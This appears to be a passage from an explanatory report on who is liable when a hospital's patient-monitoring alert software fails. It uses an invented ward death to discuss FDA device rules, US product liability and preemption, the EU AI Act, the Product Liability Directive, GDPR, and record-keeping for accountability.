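The FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions, but only if it meets four conditions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them:

- The software must not process images, laboratory test signals, or signals and patterns from a "signal acquisition system", such as ECG leads with their electronics.
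- It must display, analyse or print medical information.
- It must support a health professional's decision or offer recommendations, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It must let the professional check the basis of a recommendation, so that they do not mainly rely on the software.

Software that analyses a sensor stream does not meet the first condition. The FDA had regulated such products for many years, and the exemption did not change that. Treating them differently also makes practical sense, because a doctor can compare a recommendation with a potassium result but cannot check by eye how software processed thousands of readings.

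The FDA interprets "pattern" as several sequential or repeated measurements. One of its examples is software that uses hourly oxygen saturation and heart rate readings to spot deterioration and alert a clinician. Such software is a device even if the readings come from the patient's record instead of directly from the sensor. The alert software in the invented case is therefore a device.

Scores based on a nurse's four-hourly checks are closer to the boundary, because the FDA generally does not consider routine vital signs from separate encounters a pattern. But an urgent alert would probably fail the other conditions. The FDA lists software that detects sepsis from patient information and raises an alarm as a device, because a clinician has too little time to check the basis for the alarm and because of automation bias. The time span of a prediction can also determine whether the agency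 enforces device rules. It does not intend to enforce them for some software that predicts future heart disease from ordinary risk factors, but it does if the same software predicts an event within 24 hours.

The FDA's current guidance, dated 29 January 2026, makes a minor correction to the 6 January version. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found it unusual that the FDA had made substantial changes without first asking for public comment. One change allows software to offer a single recommendation, instead of a list, if only one option is clinically appropriate. This doesn't help a ward alert, because it still fails the other conditions. The guidance is not binding, so a court could interpret the law differently.

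The FDA has published nothing since then that replaces this guidance. It set a 19 October deadline for comments on its August discussion paper on generative AI, and Taylor reports that it plans to issue draft guidance on the subject in fiscal 2027. Hospitals that build their own models may eventually get separate rules for them. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, for a law covering models that academic medical centres develop and use. Such a hospital would be both maker and user, so it could not blame a vendor for a design fault.

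### Negligence and product liability in US courts

Whether software counts as a medical device affects what a company must do before selling it, but does not determine who pays after a death. The family could sue the hospital for its staff's negligence and for its own negligence, such as leaving a faulty network in use. According to AJMC, US law generally holds physicians liable for negligence even when AI was involved, while hospitals may share that liability and vendors have limited exposure. In the invented case, the physician has a reasonable defence because nobody reported the alerts, but the decision to increase the opioid without closer checks would still need justification.

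The family could also claim that the software maker sold an unsafe design or gave inadequate warnings. Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024) explains that courts have hesitated to apply product liability to software because it is not tangible. Most states also require proof that a reasonable, safer design existed, which version 4.2 would help the family provide. US evidence rules often exclude improvements made after an injury, but the maker released version 4.2 before the death.

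The maker may have another defence, preemption, because federal law blocks state claims that would impose safety requirements on a device beyond those the FDA has set for it. The Supreme Court applied this rule to devices with full premarket approval in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). A New York federal court applied it to a cochlear implant in March 2026, according to Reed Smith's *The narrow gap is not wide enough for Wieder*. But in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed claims over a pacemaker part that the FDA had cleared as equivalent to an older one.

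The decided case most like the invented one is *Dickson v. Dexcom Inc*, which falls between these two. In 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana considered a claim by a pregnant woman with type 1 diabetes. She alleged that her Dexcom G6 glucose monitor failed to warn her of low glucose before she crashed her car at 65 miles an hour. Responders measured her glucose at 53 mg/dL. The user guide advised against using the device in pregnancy, but her physician had recommended it.

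Dexcom first argued that the plaintiff had agreed to private arbitration by accepting the terms of its phone app. The judge rejected this because the monitor works without the app, and the app's screen did not make clear that she was giving up claims about the monitor itself. But the judge accepted Dexcom's preemption defence, which holds that federal requirements override conflicting state law. The G6 was a new type of moderate-risk device, and the FDA had set "special controls" for its design, testing and labelling. In September 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana dismissed her last claim, that Dexcom should have strengthened its warnings. Her evidence included analyses of reports to the FDA, but these did not show a new or greater risk.

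The court never decided whether the monitor had failed. Tauber (2024), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend manufacturers, notes that the plaintiff did not allege that Dexcom had broken FDA rules. Such a claim might have survived, because it would have enforced the federal requirements instead of adding to them. The special controls for such monitors address lost communication with connected devices, for example. If similar controls applied to the ward software, the family would do better to argue that the maker had breached them than that it should have done more than they required.

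Under preemption, patients may have the weakest legal claims when they are injured by the devices the FDA has examined most closely. Its defenders argue that a jury considers one injured person, whereas the FDA weighs risks and benefits for everyone. That is a reasonable argument against letting juries decide how devices should be designed, but preemption can leave an injured patient without compensation even if the device was faulty.

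Courts have decided few cases on this question. Stanford HAI reviewed 803 court cases and found 51 relevant decisions on physical injuries from AI or other software, some of them outside healthcare. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, the software licence in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* helped the vendor's defence because it left final responsibility for interpreting scans with the clinic. The California Department of Public Health's *California Device Recall Information Sheet* from February 2025 describes a rare software error that could delay an alarm on the receiver for Dexcom's G6 monitor. MedTech Dive reports a proposed class action over alleged alert failures in the newer G7, but the complaint does not establish that those failures occurred.

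### The EU's AI Act

The EU has adopted detailed duties for high-risk AI in medicine, but most do not apply yet. The AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. Monitoring software that could miss immediate danger to a patient normally needs such an assessment. An alarm that sounds when a reading falls below 90% is probably not AI under the Act, because people wrote the entire rule it follows, but the EU's medical device rules already cover it.

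Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). According to a European Parliament summary, the high-risk duties will now apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems. These stand-alone systems include some software for sorting emergency patients.

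From those dates, a maker must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, keep technical documents, and test accuracy and security. The system must record events automatically and allow effective human oversight. A hospital must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, monitor the system and report serious incidents to the maker. In the invented case, one question would be whether the nurse had the time and information to oversee the alerts, or could only silence them on a phone.

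Hospitals must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. That minimum is too short for a legal dispute, since a family may not see a lawyer that soon after a death. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the European Commission may also limit these duties where medical device law already has similar requirements.

The AI Act gives the family no right to compensation. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier, but withdrew it. Families must therefore rely on national negligence law and product liability.

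### The new Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 will make claims against software makers easier. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, regardless of when the injury occurs. If the hospital's software went on the market in 2025, the 1985 directive would still apply to a death in 2027. A later update that substantially changes the software could bring it under the new rules.

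The new directive expressly includes software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The family must prove that the product was defective and caused the death, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider foreseeable use, how the product works with other products, and cybersecurity. Wireless networks fail, so software looks defective if it loses an urgent alert without warning anyone.

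The directive also makes claims easier to prove. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant records. If the maker refuses, the court must presume the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, so a breach of the AI Act could help a family's claim. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family may need to show only that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. The maker can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

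A maker can be liable for failing to supply a safety update such as version 4.2, but not simply because a customer failed to install it. If version 4.1 was already defective when the hospital bought it, however, the maker would have to pay the family in full despite the hospital's delay in installing the update. The maker could then try to recover a share from the hospital.

A sensor maker can be liable too, and one European decision would help the family. In a 2015 case about Boston Scientific pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, the EU's Court of Justice held that a court could treat every device in a group with a suspected fault as defective, without proof that the particular device had failed. But the decision came under the old directive and concerned implants whose failure could kill. A court might not extend it to an oximeter that reads two points too high, especially as many competing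 models have a similar error.

### Data protection and automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If the decision uses health data, the organisation generally needs the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. An automatic insulin dose could fall under this rule, but a ward alert usually doesn't because a nurse decides what to do.

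Having a person formally make the decision may not be enough to avoid the rule on automated decisions. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a deterioration score might count if staff almost always followed it when choosing who got an intensive care bed. In 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how their data led to the result, and that a formula alone would not be enough.

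These rights would probably not help in the invented case. The GDPR does not protect the data of people who have died, although member states can add their own rules. The family would have to rely on national laws on access to medical records, or seek a disclosure order under the new Product Liability Directive.

### Who should bear the loss?

Traditionally, the clinician stays responsible, because a nurse or doctor can examine the patient, has information the software lacks, and can be questioned by the family. Berz largely defends this for diagnostic AI, but argues that institutions should share the responsibility. On this view, a doctor has a duty to follow a system only if regulators have approved it, a body such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand its scope and output. Better average accuracy alone is not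 enough. A doctor who departs from a system that meets these conditions should have a reason based on evidence, not just unease.

This works well for a doctor with time to consider a scan, but less well for a nurse with 31 alerts and eight patients. It does not work at all when an alert has not arrived. The nurse could have done better at 01:50, but could not have acted on the third alert between 02:14 and 02:31 because it had not yet arrived.

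Others argue that makers should bear more of the loss as their systems become more autonomous. A maker chooses the design, receives complaints from many hospitals and can spread the cost of injuries through its prices. If an insulin pump chooses a dose while its owner sleeps, there may be nobody else to hold responsible. The FDA's proposed risk scales also rate greater autonomy as riskier, and even the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports that general approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026).

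Makers can reply that they don't control a hospital's network, staffing or alarm limits. Heavier liability could also lead a company that fears lawsuits over missed events but not over false alarms to lower its alert thresholds, giving nurses even more alerts to check. Courts could reduce this problem by also treating an unmanageable number of false alarms as a possible design defect. A licence term stating that a clinician makes the final decision should not be enough for makers to avoid liability if the product leaves the clinician no time to decide.

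A third group of writers worries that clinicians are blamed for systems they cannot control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator to the part of a car that collapses to protect the passengers. In a failure, the person nearest the machine takes the blame, which protects the company and the technology. This could easily happen in the invented case, where the alert log has the nurse's name beside two silenced alerts, while the decision to postpone version 4.2 may appear only in an email. Even if the hospital pays, the nurse could lose a job or a licence.

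This concern does not excuse every mistake. The nurse knew about the low readings and could have asked a colleague to look. A fair investigation would examine what a competent nurse could have done in the same conditions, and then who created them.

No-fault compensation avoids much of this dispute by separating payment from blame. New Zealand pays for injuries caused by treatment, including some that result from equipment failure or late care, without requiring proof of negligence. In return, injured people generally cannot sue for compensatory damages. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* argues that AI strengthens the case for no-fault compensation. Under these schemes, a family does not have to work out which of five parties was careless, and staff have less reason to hide errors.

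No-fault schemes still have to decide what caused the injury. New Zealand excludes harm caused wholly or substantially by the patient's existing illness, so the experts could still disagree about the chance of survival at 02:17. A scheme can also weaken the incentive to prevent harm if careless hospitals and makers pay no more than careful ones. Charging organisations with repeated failures higher contributions would help, provided regulators can still investigate and order changes.

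In the invented case, the hospital should probably bear the largest share of the loss. It knew the network was failing, chose not to have a bedside alarm and left the update uninstalled. The software maker should also contribute, because it sold an alert system that did not detect undelivered alerts. The case against the sensor maker is weaker, unless the raw signal shows that a more accurate reading would have triggered an alert much earlier. If the system had been a closed loop that reduced the opioid by itself, its maker should bear more of the loss.

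### Records that make accountability possible

None of these positions can be applied fairly if nobody can reconstruct the night. A hospital would need at least the following:

- **An event log.** Besides sending times and responses, it should show when each alert reached the phone and appeared on its screen. "Alert sent 02:14" does not show that anyone could have seen it.
- **The signal itself.** Readings and signal quality from the minutes around each alert can help distinguish a loose probe from a real drop.
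- **Version and settings records.** These should include alarm limits, software and sensor versions, updates that the hospital postponed, and the reasons.
- **Clock checks.** The hospital should regularly record the difference between each device's clock and a master clock.
- **Working conditions.** Staffing and the number of alerts per nurse show whether a prompt response was realistic.
- **Named owners.** One person should be responsible for alarm limits, another for updates and another for alert delivery, each with a deputy and the power to act.

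The storage needed is small here too. Ten minutes of an oximeter waveform at 100 two-byte samples a second takes 120 kilobytes. At the alert rate planned in the surgical pilot, a 25-bed ward would need about 2.5 gigabytes a year to save that much for every alert. Bagave and colleagues warn that extra processing can burden small connected devices, but a hospital server can keep most of these records.

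The hospital should preserve the sensor, phone and logs immediately after a death, before anyone resets or updates them. Berz argues that courts can draw an adverse inference against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information it controlled. That gives a hospital a reason to keep logs even when it fears what they might show.

The incident report should also go outside the hospital. In the US, if a device may have contributed to a death, the hospital has ten working days to report it to the FDA and the manufacturer. The manufacturer then generally has 30 calendar days to report to the FDA. In the EU, a manufacturer has at most ten days to report a death that its device caused or may have caused. Current EU device rules largely let member states decide what hospitals must report.

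Reports are more useful if they include the number of patients using the device and the number of alerts it sent. The Louisiana judge noted that the researcher whose analyses the plaintiff relied on had warned that event counts can mislead when the amount of use is unknown. Ten delayed alerts would point to a serious fault if the device had sent a thousand, but might not if it had sent ten million. A named person at the hospital should also check whether the maker responded and whether other wards still run the same version.
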